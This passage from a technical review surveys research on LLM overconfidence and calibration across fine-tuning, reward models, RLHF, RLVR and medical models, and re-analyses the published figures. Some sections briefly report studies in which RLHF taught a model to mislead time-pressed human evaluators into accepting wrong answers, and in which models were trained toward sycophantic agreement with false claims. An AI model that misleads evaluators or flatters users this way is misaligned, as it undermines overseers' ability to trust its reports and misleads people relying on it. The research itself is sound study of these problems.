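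These follow-ups support the basic effect and refine its explanation, but they don't show how large it is in the largest current assistants. The original experiment takes a lot of computation to repeat, since sorting the questions alone took more than 15 million model runs. It tested only one model, with short answers and full fine-tuning. Some developers have nevertheless acted on the idea. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose examples for Llama 3's instruction tuning that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

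### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Forgetting cannot explain errors about facts the model never had. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started from the training loss to predict what a model will answer in such cases. If the model has no information that links an unfamiliar question to its answer, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn one "blind guess" for all such questions:

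$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer of unfamiliar training example $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $P$ is a single distribution over answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the best $P$ matches how often each target answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this distribution whenever it later received an unfamiliar question.

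They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions. In one training set, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities approached 50% each for B and C. When the target answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly, the probabilities approached 25% for each letter.

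A second experiment used TriviaQA and three sets of training answers:

- With true answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly replied "I don't know".
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, it used the phrase about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

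The random placement shows that the method depends on which examples get the reply "I don't know", not on how many do. That reply fits every unfamiliar example, so the model can reduce its loss on all of them by learning to link lack of information to one phrase. It can't do this with true answers, which differ from one example to the next. The result supports Schulman's view that the model has some usable signal of what it knows.

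The same principle held in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so answering had a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right was above 60%. The model declined more often as questions became less familiar. When declining also scored −3, it guessed instead.

Reward models can also guess when they score unfamiliar claims. If a reward model is trained on another model's text, many of the claims unfamiliar to it may be true, and it may then give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training a reward model on text from its own base model, in which unfamiliar claims are mostly false. In biographies written by a model trained with this reward model, 64% of claims were true, compared with 53% using a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text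 and 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone. For film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

### The price of "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried "I don't know" as the target for Unknown examples, in the training set that was half Unknown. They report accuracy only on the questions the model answered, but multiplying by the share answered gives the results for all questions:

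| Target for Unknown examples | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, at peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", at peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answer, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, the change removed about one in six of the right answers, and about five wrong answers for every right one lost. This is an improvement when a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, which is almost certainly true for a drug dose.

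In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first asked the base model every training question. They then kept the true answer as the target but added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The method therefore still trains on unfamiliar facts, although their models made only one pass through the data.

They scored the models by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share of right answers over successive cut-offs. On the MMLU subjects in its training data, LLaMA 13B scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On other subjects, it scored 77.4, compared with 67.4. But on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the gains on trained subjects were below half a point, and on other subjects LLaMA 7B scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision also rises with accuracy, so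 the gains don't come only from better discrimination.

On three sets of unanswerable questions, R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of the time, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35% of the time. These figures don't measure needless refusals, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

A variant called R-Tuning-U sorts the questions without an answer key. It asks the model each question ten times and labels the half with the least consistent answers "unsure". Always labeling half is crude, because if a model knew 80% of the training answers, at least three-fifths of the questions labeled "unsure" would be ones whose answers it knew. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied R-Tuning to models that look up documents, citing its broad adoption.

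### Copied phrases in longer answers

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 base models on public instruction datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, either updating all the weights or training a LoRA adapter. They then compared each token of the replies with the base model's prediction at the same point. LoRA mainly changed the first few words of each sentence and left the rest close to what the base model would have written, whereas full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout.

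Many of the new tokens came from the training answers. Four experts marked phrases that were false or unhelpful, and about 72% of these phrases also appeared in the training data. When the experts searched for likely sources, they traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from full fine-tuning to training examples about similar concepts. For instance, when asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model reused material from answers about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. For LoRA, the experts traced 13.9% of 500 phrases to examples about similar concepts.

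These percentages are shares of each method's errors, so they don't show how many errors each method caused. Common phrases will also appear in thousands of training answers by chance, and deciding that one example caused an error requires judgement. The difference between the methods is still too large to dismiss, and it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that LoRA harmed calibration less.

GPT-4 also rated the replies for factuality. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher than a fully fine-tuned one trained on 326,000, although the two differed in training data as well as method. However, LoRA learned little, and increasing its training data by a factor of 52 or even 326 made no significant difference. LoRA also may not be the best choice for a company with better data, since Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B outscored all the models that Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned.

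Models can copy the length of training answers as well as their wording. After full fine-tuning on long expert answers, Llama 2 often began a reply correctly and then invented details to extend it. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and trained the model again. The new model's answers were more factual and helpful but had less depth.

### Adapting long demonstrations to the model

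In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) showed that more accurate demonstrations can produce a less accurate model. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without access to retrieved documents, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. They scored the results with FActScore, the percentage of individual claims in a text that are correct. The biographies written with documents scored 55.4, and those written without them scored 39.1. But the model trained on the biographies written with documents scored 35.7, while the model trained on the others scored 37.9.

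That gap is small, but the gap with DPO was much larger. Training the model to prefer biographies written using documents over its own reduced its score to 23.5. Training it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies gave a score of 41.6.

The full method sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. For factual ones, the demonstrations are the base model's own answers, which it writes after seeing five human-written examples. For the others, such as requests for a story, the demonstrations are human answers. Lin and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 70B. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's replies to those of the model trained on human answers.

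| Demonstrations | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with five examples) | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 | Not given |
| Human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 | 50.0% |
| Base model's own answers | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5 | 48.1% |
| FLAME mixture | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 | 51.2% |

Human demonstrations made the biographies longer, but only about 30% of the added claims were true. FLAME removed 7.3 false claims per biography, along with 1.2 true ones, without reducing general helpfulness. It did not improve factual accuracy on a mixed set of knowledge-intensive instructions, where FActScore was 54.4 with human demonstrations and 54.2 with FLAME.

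FLAME's second stage used DPO on pairs of responses, some ranked by helpfulness and others by a fact-checking program. Compared with standard training, it reduced false claims per biography from 35.0 to 28.5 and slightly increased true ones. Using only the fact-checked pairs, without FLAME's first stage, reduced false claims further, to 23.9. But that model was substantially less helpful, winning only 40.8% of comparisons with the standard one.

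Other methods edit the human answers. UNIT-cut splits each answer into claims, estimates how uncertain the model is about each, and deletes the uncertain ones before training. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), this improves truthfulness but often makes answers less informative. The uncertainty estimate may also poorly reflect what the model knows. And deleting a claim doesn't remove the unstated knowledge that the rest of the answer depends on.

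UNIT-ref keeps the whole answer and trains the model to add a note flagging the claims it is uncertain about. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) found no significant change in the truthfulness or helpfulness of the answers themselves. The notes identified false claims better than chance, but they were better at identifying claims the model was uncertain about.

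### What this implies for specialist data

Specialist training sets probably contain more facts that are new to the base model than general ones do. In a dataset of rare diseases or recent trial results, most of the facts may have appeared once or never in the model's pretraining data. If the trivia results carry over to medicine, many passes over such a dataset would damage the model's use of medical facts it already had. This is an inference, because Gekhman and colleagues did not test specialist data.

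Interference could make the problem worse in medicine, where many drugs have similar names. Learning the dose of a new drug might change the model's answer about an older drug whose name ends similarly. This is also an inference, drawn from an experiment with invented cities.

Specialist training can still improve performance in a field, even if it damages some older knowledge. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) cites a chip-design model, fine-tuned from Llama 2, that was about 20% more accurate on chip-design tasks than the original. In the medical comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, however, a LoRA model trained on 1,000 general examples beat one fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

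The choice of development questions could decide whether early stopping works. Gekhman and colleagues stopped training when accuracy peaked on facts that were not in the training set. A hospital that instead tested its model on the new guidelines would see scores rise with every pass, and would keep training while the model's older knowledge deteriorated.

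## Human raters, reward models and reinforcement learning runs

A common explanation for overconfidence in assistants is that it comes from the people who compare answers for preference training, rather than from the demonstrations. If these raters prefer answers that sound certain, the reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning then makes the policy sound certain whether or not it is right.

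Overconfidence could enter this process in several ways:

- Raters may like confident answers, or fail to notice the errors in them.
- The reward model may favour confidence more than its raters did, or in kinds of text that they never judged.
- The reward may ignore confidence altogether, so that a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer and the model gains nothing by expressing doubt.

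Each cause needs a different fix. For example, better instructions for raters would not help if the reward model assigns the wrong rewards to confidence scores that no rater saw.

### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several language models. One group looked for ten kinds of error, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. In a regression of quality on errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and departures from the source text lowered it much less. This may be partly because raters can see a refusal at once but need to do some research to find a factual error.

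The researchers then varied the tone of the answers by adding a hidden instruction to some prompts, telling the model to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a subset. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
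|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' judgements would therefore learn that assertive answers are more accurate, the opposite of what the researchers found.

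The researchers' error rates are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference could be due to chance. But crowdworkers found errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in about a quarter, and that gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

This experiment tests the effect of tone but does not fully isolate it. The instruction also changed content, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. Rewriting the same claims in two tones would separate the effects.

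The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is only correlational. Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68, and Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the models also differed in base model and training data.

### Hedging and agreement

Raters may also dislike expressions of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and preference datasets to find where overconfident wording comes from. They conclude that RLHF is a key contributor and that human annotators are biased against uncertainty.

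A rater who cannot check the facts could reasonably prefer unhedged answers, because a hedge can be a sign of a worse answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine assistants to express their certainty on MMLU questions, answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, and answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure" were right 32% of the time. But when the reward for sounding certain changes how often the model hedges, the absence of a hedge becomes weaker evidence that the answer is right.

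This preference can also favor answers that don't claim certainty. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw the opening words of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on about 90% of answers that opened by expressing certainty and nearly 90% of those with plain openings, such as "The answer is", but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. When assistants weren't asked to express certainty, only about 5% of their answers contained certain or hedged wording, so most were the plain kind that participants usually relied on.

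In another version of the game, participants saw 50 complete answers and learned after each choice whether they had chosen correctly. When five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded, participants scored lower both in those rounds and in the later ones, where the wording was reliable again. Each condition had only 25 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed existing human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. This is a correlation, and answers that agree with the user may also be better in other ways. According to Hosking and colleagues' summary, the paper also found that optimising for preferences can make models more sycophantic and less truthful.

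Raters' habits can change with their instructions, so RLHF can produce too much hedging as well as too little. OpenAI suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because its labellers had been asked to reward humility.

### Confidence scores in reward models

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested reward models by changing only the confidence stated with an answer. The researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that labels one answer in each pair as better. They told the reward models that answers would end with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores, with high scores between 7 and 10 and low scores between 0 and 3.

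In one test, the reward model compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high score and one with a low score. In another, it compared a better answer that had a low score with a worse answer that had a high score. The percentages below come from the published counts. Tülu 2 was trained with DPO, which fits an implicit reward, so it can serve as a reward model.

| Reward model | Picks better answer, no scores | Picks better answer, scores reversed | Favours high score on better answer | Favours high score on worse answer |
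|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| The same, after correction | 82% | 69% | 64% | 38% |

ArmoRM nearly always favoured the answer with the higher score, even when RewardBench labels that answer as worse. When the worse answer had the higher score, ArmoRM picked the better one less than half the time. The bias was much weaker in Tülu 2.

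Because the answers are identical, this shows that the score itself raises the reward, but not that the raters taught the reward model to do this. Ordinary preference data seldom contains numerical confidence scores, and the reward model may have learned from other text that "Confidence: 2" usually follows a poor answer. That would be an error in the reward model even if every rater had judged tone perfectly.

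### From the reward model to the policy

To test whether the bias carries over to the policy, the researchers compared two assistants, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, before and after preference training. They asked each model to answer common-sense questions and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. After preference training, the confidence scores covered a narrower range and clustered near the top.

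In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, the researchers also ran PPO themselves, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested each on six question sets, with and without written reasoning. The paper reports that PPO made calibration worse, but its own results show a higher expected calibration error (ECE) in 11 of the 24 comparisons and a lower one in 13. Higher confidence did not reliably mean worse calibration, because accuracy often rose too.

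Another variant gives better evidence about the reward model. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts included no request for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to evaluate. In the variant, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included that request, and the unmodified reward model scored the answer and the confidence together. The table shows each model's ECE and AUROC, averaged over all 12 tests. PPO-M and PPO-C are the paper's corrections.

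| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.387 | 0.560 | 0.369 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.369 | 0.548 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.373 | 0.545 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.559 |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 0.324 | 0.568 |

Rewarding stated confidence through the biased reward model clearly harmed Llama. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, Llama's stated confidence averaged 94% after instruction tuning, 95% after PPO and 99% after PPO with confidence prompts. Its final AUROC was 0.522, close to chance. The change was small for Mistral.

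### Correcting the reward

PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Take existing preference pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and add the request for a confidence score to each prompt.
2. Make two copies of each answer, one with a random high score and one with a random low score.
3. Fine-tune the reward model to prefer the high score on the better answer and the low score on the worse one.
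4. Run PPO with the corrected reward model, on prompts that sometimes ask for a confidence.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big) + \log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)\big],$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, $h$ and $l$ are high and low scores, $R$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss only compares copies of the same answer, so it cannot teach a new reward model which answers are better. For this reason, the researchers apply it to a reward model that somebody has already trained.

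PPO-M and PPO with confidence prompts use the same kind of prompts but different reward models. Correcting the reward model lowered average ECE from 0.403 to 0.315 for Llama and from 0.373 to 0.299 for Mistral. This is the paper's best evidence that reward-model bias causes overconfidence in the policy, because it comes from an intervention on the reward model.

PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its output. The software removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with $\Delta$, a running average of recent rewards. The final reward is

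$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer with a reward of 1.5 earns 1.9 with a confidence of 0.9 but only 1.1 with a confidence of 0.1. For an answer with a reward of 0.5, the same confidences give 0.1 and 0.9.

The formula rewards confidence in good answers, but not accurate probabilities. Because it is linear in $s$, a confidence of 1 maximizes it whenever the expected reward is above average, however slightly. The KL penalty and incomplete training may keep scores away from the extremes. PPO-M has a related weakness, because it labels one answer in each pair as deserving high confidence even when both are wrong.

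The AUROC figures suggest that both methods mainly lower the model's confidence. For Llama, AUROC stayed at about 0.56 while ECE fell substantially.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C reduced helpfulness much compared with PPO. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations, Llama scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, which contains 500 technical requests, it scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, respectively. Mistral's scores fell by at most 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and rose slightly on MT-Bench. For both models, average accuracy on the question sets was at least as high after PPO-M and PPO-C as after PPO.

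The researchers also added the PPO-M loss to DPO and used the combination to train an existing Mistral DPO model further. Average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63, so this version did improve discrimination. When they instead continued ordinary DPO on the same data, without the confidence terms, ECE fell by more than half as much.

### Convincing evaluators

RLHF can also mislead people in ways other than stated confidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people judged a model's answers under time limits. The tasks were questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. RLHF did not make the model better at these tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

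This before-and-after comparison tests RLHF as a whole, so it doesn't identify which feature of the answers convinced people. Assertive wording, more elaborate arguments or code that is harder to check may each have contributed. The comparison does show that rising human approval is poor evidence of rising accuracy when evaluators have little time, as is normal for busy clinicians.

### Rewarding agreement directly

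If sycophancy causes miscalibration, a model trained to agree with false claims should become overconfident. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. The model was trained for 750 steps with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. A control model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 correct trivia answers.

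The experiment did not find the calibration collapse described in the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE based on token confidence was 0.097 for the original model (95% interval 0.075 to 0.126), 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic model (0.082 to 0.135). The *p*-value for the difference between the original and sycophantic models was 0.38, so a difference at least this large would be common even if the training had no effect.

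The experiment could not detect a small effect, but its result is hard to reconcile with one as large as the 13-point average rise that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured after full post-training. Sahoo suggests the training was too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts.

The test may also have missed the effect because ordinary MMLU questions contain no user opinion. A model could learn to give in to users without changing its token probabilities on such questions. Asking the same questions with and without an answer suggested by the user would test for this. Because the reward favored certain-sounding words as well as agreement, even a clear rise in ECE would not have shown that agreement was the cause.

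Sahoo then fitted a correction that, unlike temperature scaling, can change the order of the options. On the 800 remaining questions, ECE fell to 0.060 for the original model, 0.037 for the control and 0.042 for the sycophantic model. Sahoo interprets the 0.005 gap between the control and the sycophantic model as damage that the correction could not repair. This gap is too small to support that claim, especially as the original model had the highest error of the three.

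### Training without human judges

RLVR seems to increase overconfidence even though it uses neither raters nor a learned reward model, which suggests that these are not the only sources of the problem. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and a correct-or-incorrect reward. The model's average confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a competition for school students, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

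Accuracy on the same competition also rose, from 27.5% to 42.5%, but the model was more confident in its wrong answers than before. Its confidence averaged 0.98 and 57.5% of its answers were wrong, so its average confidence in the wrong answers must have been at least 0.96, even if its confidence in every right answer was 1.

Whether this counts as worse calibration depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues report ECE alongside positive calibration error (PCE), which is meant to capture only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. These are averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

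| Model and confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR, token confidence | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After RLVR, token confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Before RLVR, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| After RLVR, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Only PCE for token confidence supports the claim that calibration error grew. ECE fell for both measures of confidence, largely because the model solved more problems. The published PCE values also cannot come from the paper's formula, which adds up only some of the terms in ECE and so can never give a larger value. They may instead average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the overconfident answers alone. The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret. It means that confidence, on either measure, became less useful for telling right answers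 from wrong ones.

The rise in confidence fits the earlier prediction that a right-or-wrong reward is enough to cause it, without human preferences or errors in a learned reward model. Ma and colleagues try to prove the stronger claim that, without a term encouraging variety, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution, but a policy that spread its probability over several correct solutions would earn the same reward. Neither kind of policy would be rewarded for expressing doubt about a new problem.

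#### Separating the two objectives

Ma and colleagues argue that adding a penalty for miscalibration to the reward conflicts with improving accuracy when the model is overconfident. Confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, so training the model to give fewer confident answers also leads it to give fewer right ones.

Their calculation treats accuracy as a fixed target. If $C$ is average confidence and $A$ is accuracy, one can also reduce the gap $C - A$ by raising $A$. With a squared penalty $(C-A)^2$, and accuracy free to change, the same inner product between the two training directions becomes

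$$2(C-A)\big(\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big),$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\phi$ is the confidence in that answer. Because $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance cannot exceed the variance, so the expression is never negative for an overconfident model and the conflict disappears. The theory therefore doesn't establish that the two aims must conflict, although they may still do so in practice.

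The proposed method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), keeps the objectives apart:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a separating marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. It does this eight times for each problem, and a program checks the answers.
3. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The confidence earns more the closer it is to a target, which mixes the correctness of that answer with the share of the eight answers that were right.
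5. Each reward adjusts only the tokens it concerns, so a poor confidence score does not penalise the reasoning before it.

For example, suppose five of the eight answers are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. A target based only on correctness would be 1 or 0, which varies more from one sample to the next.

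DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.128 for stated confidence. Discrimination also improved greatly, with an AUROC of 0.914 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.556 for stated confidence after ordinary RLVR. These AUROC figures are imprecise because an AIME year has only 30 problems. On programming problems, average accuracy was almost the same as after ordinary RLVR, while ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.175.

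A rival method, RLCR, which adds a Brier-score penalty to a single shared reward, had nearly the same ECE on mathematics, 0.139, with an accuracy of 56.5%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to combining the objectives. But ordinary RLVR also fell to 57.4% when the model had to state a confidence, so the penalty itself accounts for at most about one percentage point of RLCR's deficit on mathematics. RLCR trailed ordinary RLVR by more on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, where it solved 26.7% and RLVR solved 32.0%.

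The best evidence for separating the objectives comes from removing only that separation from DCPO. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, and ECE doubled to 0.258. Without the group average, ECE rose only to 0.138, although accuracy fell by two points. Without the correctness of the individual answer, ECE rose to 0.209. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model on tasks that a program can grade, and most clinical questions have no such program.

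## Medical models compared with the models they were built from

A medical model can inherit faults from the general model it was built from, and medical training may worsen or reduce them. Suppose the ECE on clinical questions is 0.05 for a base model, 0.15 for the assistant trained from it, and 0.18 for a medical model trained from that assistant. General post-training raised the ECE by 0.10, and medical training raised it by another 0.03. If the medical model's ECE were 0.12, medical training would have lowered it by 0.03 from the assistant's 0.15.

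### General instruction tuning on medical questions

Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, tested base models and their assistant versions on questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. They altered the questions to create three tests:

- **False confidence.** The prompt shows a question with a randomly chosen answer, supposedly from a student. The model has to judge that answer and give the correct one.
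- **None of the above.** "None of the above" replaces the correct option, so the model has to reject all the others.
- **Fake questions.** The question is nonsense, such as how to diagnose a disease of the oesophagus in a mermaid, and the correct reply is "I do not know".

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | False confidence | None of the above | Fake questions |
|---|---|---|---|
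| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.5 | 69.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.4 | 31.1 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 1.7 | 74.4 | 89.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 8.0 | 33.4 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 42.2 | 77.5 | 97.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 13.3 | 15.0 | 5.5 |
| Falcon 40B, base | 18.7 | 58.7 | 99.9 |
| Falcon 40B, instruct | 1.1 | 55.7 | 99.4 |

Pal and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF made the models worse at controlling hallucination, especially in the Llama family. But part of the drop in scores may come from the answer format. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured format with named fields, and the software could not read 41% of Llama 2 70B Chat's replies on the false-confidence test and 25% on the none-of-the-above test. If all the unreadable replies had contained the right answer, the scores would have been about 54% and 40%. Format could therefore explain the whole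 drop on the false-confidence test, but less than half of the drop on the none-of-the-above test. It explains none of the drop on fake questions, where every reply was readable.

A more basic flaw is that every question within a test has the same right answer, "None of the above" in one test and "I do not know" in another. A model that always chose that answer would score 100% without recognising that anything was wrong with the questions. Falcon 40B may have got its near-perfect score on fake questions this way, since it got only 19% on the false-confidence test. Mixing in ordinary questions, for which these answers are wrong, would show whether the base models could tell the two kinds of question apart.

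Several false-confidence scores are also too low to measure medical knowledge. Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, yet six of the ten open-weight models scored below 2%. These six probably failed to reply in the way the scoring required.

Pal and colleagues also asked the models to recall links and titles of articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The Llama 2 chat models did better than their base models, with average scores of 11% to 20% compared with 1% to 10%. However, a score of 40.46% appears seven times, across four models. These models are very unlikely to have recalled exactly the same number of articles. More plausibly, they gave some default reply that the scoring accepted for 40.46% of the items, so these results are weak evidence of what the models remember.

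General instruction tuning seems to help slightly on ordinary medical questions. *M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) tested open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on 16 multiple-choice question sets and six sets with free-text answers. On the multiple-choice sets, the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B scored about 3 percentage points higher than their base models. MPT 7B gained 4 points, but its base model had scored no better than random guessing, so the tuned model may only have learned to answer in the right form. Falcon 7B lost 3 points.

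The smaller Llama 2 chat models gained about 3 points on these ordinary questions but lost around 40 on the none-of-the-above test, so general tuning can't have erased much of their medical knowledge. It more likely changed how readily the models choose one of the options offered, though only a test with both kinds of question would establish this. Such a change could still harm a patient whose condition isn't on the list.

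### Choosing a baseline for a medical model

M-QALM also includes three models with medical training. Developers fine-tuned ChatDoctor and MedAlpaca for medical use, and continued PMC-LLaMA's pretraining on biomedical text before its medical instruction tuning. The table compares their average multiple-choice accuracy with that of two general models of the same size.

| Medical model | Accuracy | LLaMA 1, base | Llama 2, chat |
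|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor 7B | 42.8% | 31.9% | 45.9% |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 48.8% | 31.9% | 45.9% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 53.7% | 44.1% | 50.3% |

The medical models score 10 to 17 points higher than the LLaMA 1 base models, and from 3 points lower to 3 points higher than the Llama 2 chat models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the medical training. The LLaMA 1 models had no instruction tuning, which might have raised their scores even without medical examples, and the Llama 2 models had different pretraining. Isolating the effect would require a comparison with LLaMA 1 models that had general instruction tuning.

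Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the medical models had no more medical knowledge than other open models. Flan-T5, a general instruction-tuned model from Google, scored 51.8% with only 3 billion parameters and 56.5% with 11 billion. They also cite larger commercial models' scores on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where GPT-4 scored 90.2% with specially designed prompts and Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, scored 86.5%. These comparisons can help a hospital choose between products, but they can't show how medical training changed any of the models.

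### What fine-tuning on medical questions teaches

Subramanian and colleagues also fine-tuned four general models themselves, using small adapters, so they could compare each fine-tuned model with the exact model it was built from. They trained separate copies on multiple-choice and free-text questions.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy before | After multiple-choice training |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 27.6% | 53.2% |
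| Falcon 7B | 34.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.9% | 53.5% |
| Flan-T5 3B | 51.8% | 52.9% |

The weakest models gained the most, and all four ended within about 4 points of one another. MPT started at the level of random guessing and gained 26 points, while Flan-T5, whose general training had already taught it to answer questions, gained 1 point. If the gains came mainly from learning new medical facts, Flan-T5 should have benefited too. Much of the improvement in MPT and Falcon therefore probably came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

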